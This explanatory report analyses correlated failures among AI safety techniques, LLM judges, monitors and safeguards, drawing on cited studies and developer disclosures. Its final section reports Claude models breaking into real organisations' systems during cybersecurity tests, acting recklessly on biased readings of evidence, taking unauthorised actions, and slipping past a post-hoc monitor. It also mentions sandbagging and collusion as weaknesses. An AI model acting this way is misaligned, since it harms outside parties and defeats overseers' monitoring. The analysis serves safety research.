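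| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three techniques that developers can most easily add to today's models, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. All three adjust a model after it has gained most of its abilities in earlier training, and all three need somebody who can judge its output. These shared features are coupling factors, so a developer who uses all three gets little extra protection against any of the five shared weaknesses.

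Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from these three, but their cost may stop companies from using them. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness in the table, bad generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. It isn't yet clear that they can be combined, because debate, as originally proposed, develops a model's abilities and its good behaviour together, while representation engineering works on a finished model.

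This analysis is conceptual rather than empirical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They are also inconsistent about two of the techniques they favour. In their table, they treat iterated amplification as safe from feigned good aims and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both, which would raise its weaknesses from two to four. They also list bad generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering in the table but omit it from their closing discussion.

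A table like this also omits probabilities, which can greatly change the risk. Suppose one condition has a 10% chance of arising and can affect all ten safeguards in the earlier example. If each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing under that condition, independently of the rest, the probability that the condition arises and all ten fail is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0001. The two cases would have identical entries in the table, even though all ten safeguards are more than 350 times as likely to fail in the first.

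### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have studied the narrower question of how often different language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. On average, the models matched 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did accurate models from different companies.

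These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed. They don't measure how often both fail, so they are not beta factors. Random choice is also a low baseline, since models with nothing else in common can choose the same tempting wrong answer.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for this with the measure

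similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Hard inputs, which explain much of the dependence between separately written programs, seemed to explain little of this trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

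Those models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three much newer ones from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs of responses with known labels. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges that each err on 8% of items, the formula for correlated events gives

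P(both wrong) = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

The rate at which two judges were both wrong was over seven times the 0.0064 expected under independence, close to the ratio of 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues observed. When one judge was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60% of the time. A majority vote of all three judges was right on 93.3% of items, hardly better than a single judge. Three independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 98%.

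Hossain and colleagues also express the dependence as an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number of judges and r is their average correlation. The three strong judges had an effective number of about 1.4. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5. The effective number describes how much the average of the judges' errors varies by chance, not the probability that they all fail, so it is not a count of safety layers.

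Using judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07, but a vote that included both was right on only 91.5% of items. A manager choosing between two similar programs and a different but worse one faces the same tradeoff.

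Some of the 0.56 may come from wrong labels, because every good judge appears to make the same error when a label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' other errors were independent, judges with an apparent error rate of 8% would still show a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels changed their estimate very little, but they seem to have checked this on the ten weaker judges. Those judges err on more than a third of items, so wrong labels affect their correlation much less.

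Other experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. After corrections for extreme items, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, and removing doubtful answers from the answer key made little difference. Combining thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1% or 2%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus. They had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the original program, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial common failures.

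*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison needs caution, since the human figures come from another study and some of the correlation arises because an unexpected event causes errors in everyone's forecasts.

### When one model checks another

A developer who uses one model to check another needs to know how often the checker catches that model's mistakes, and the checker's average accuracy can be a poor guide to this. If the three judges in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues checked each other, each would be right on 92% of all items but on only about 40% of those that another judge got wrong. About 60 of every hundred mistakes would get through, instead of the 8 that the average accuracy would suggest. Fewer might get through in practice, because a model can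 sometimes spot an error in a finished answer that it would have made itself.

Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges marked each answer against their own, so they accepted mistakes they shared. In a test by Goel and colleagues, nine judges graded written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model made by Alibaba, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

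*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring β for AI safeguards. It tests safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, and the test included 560 actions they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and an AI judge both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their failures were independent.

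The fixed rules do not use a language model, so this result is good evidence for diversity, but it may not hold elsewhere. Yang used a fixed list of actions, with no opponent who could adapt to the safeguards. On a separate set of cases, where every safeguard missed most of the actions, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Yang also had to decide whether to count an action as caught when a safeguard refers it to a person. Changing that decision reversed five conclusions, so the way outcomes are classified matters as much here as it does in reports of pump failures.

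Yang found that a safeguard's accuracy when tested alone does not show how much protection it adds to existing safeguards. Adding rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that three AI judges had all missed. Developers should therefore test a new safeguard with the existing ones in place.

The evidence about checking written work is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that wrote these texts and one by another company's model together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also could not verify some of the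 original model's records.

### Safety cases and risk assessment

AI developers have begun to adopt the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

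The mathematics is also at an early stage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes applying the nuclear industry's main risk assessment method to AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for advanced AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows what can happen when analysts attach probabilities to a safety case without modelling dependence. It discusses a method that gives each claim a confidence score and combines these into a score for the whole case. For large arguments, the overall score could quickly drop to zero. The method's assumptions also rule out modelling in detail how the claims relate to each other. Analysts can adjust the scores by hand, but only in an ad hoc and subjective way.

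Ignoring dependence makes redundant safeguards look safer than they are, but it can also make a safety case look weaker than it is. If a case needs twenty claims to be true and analysts are 95% confident in each, multiplying those probabilities gives 36% confidence in the whole case, which is too low if the claims rest on the same test results. Because the two errors run in opposite directions, a single overall adjustment can't correct both.

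In one of its risk reports, Anthropic sets out numbered claims about its models, lists its safeguards, and assesses the risk along separate pathways to harm. This approach resembles an event tree. Anthropic also considers whether a model could distort the evidence by deliberately doing badly on tests. Engineers would call this a search for a common cause, because such a model could make several reassuring results wrong at once.

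OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth from research to release. OpenAI contains models during research, tests and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public. To estimate how much these layers reduce the risk, an analyst would need conditional probabilities, such as the chance that monitoring misses a problem that the earlier tests also missed. If the tests and the monitoring rely on similar models, that chance could be several times the monitor's average failure rate.

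A safeguard can also fail because it isn't running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reliability engineers would count this towards the filters' unavailability, and such gaps can easily let through more dangerous requests than a filter misses while it is running. For example, a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests but is off for 5% of them lets through about 6%.

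### Tests with an open internet connection

An incident at Anthropic can be compared with the engineers' definition of common-cause failure. In some of the company's tests, its model, Claude, is asked to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, built the test environments. Claude was told it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. In seven runs, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic described six of the runs in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and added the seventh in September with a fuller analysis.

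Six of the 141,006 runs covered by the July review were harmful, or about one in 23,500. That average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular run, because all six came from one partner's environments, and four were runs of a single test whose fictional target had the same name as a real company.

This was a common-cause failure if the analyst treats each test environment as a component, since several failed because of the same misunderstanding and the shared partner was a coupling factor. But the incidents were months apart, and the environments were not backups for one another. Each had to contain its own model, so the shared cause led to more incidents but did not defeat any redundancy.

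The definition fits better if the components are the layers of protection around a single run. Anthropic had turned off the misuse filters that its released products use, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. This was safe only if the environment was sealed, and the instructions to Claude relied on that too. One false belief therefore left the connection open, made it seem safe to turn off the filters, and misled Claude, whose own restraint was the last layer left. Checking every route to the internet beforehand or watching the logs live might have exposed the mistake.

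An analyst would classify only some of this as common-cause failure. Anthropic had removed the filters, so they did not fail, and the decision to remove them belongs in the fault tree as an explicit dependence on containment. The open connection and the wrong instructions are more like the two relief valves that a technician set using the same faulty procedure.

Claude's own behaviour is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It revised this view in September, after its researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

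Correcting the wrong instructions might not have been enough to restore Mythos 5's restraint as a layer of protection. The model also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration cannot explain that case.

Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters from one of its released products would have blocked all three, and its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it wrongly treated the environment as simulated, as the model had. This is the clearest common-cause failure in the account. Anthropic found it in a test rather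 than in service, but the nuclear definition includes defects found in tests if they would have caused a failure on a real demand.
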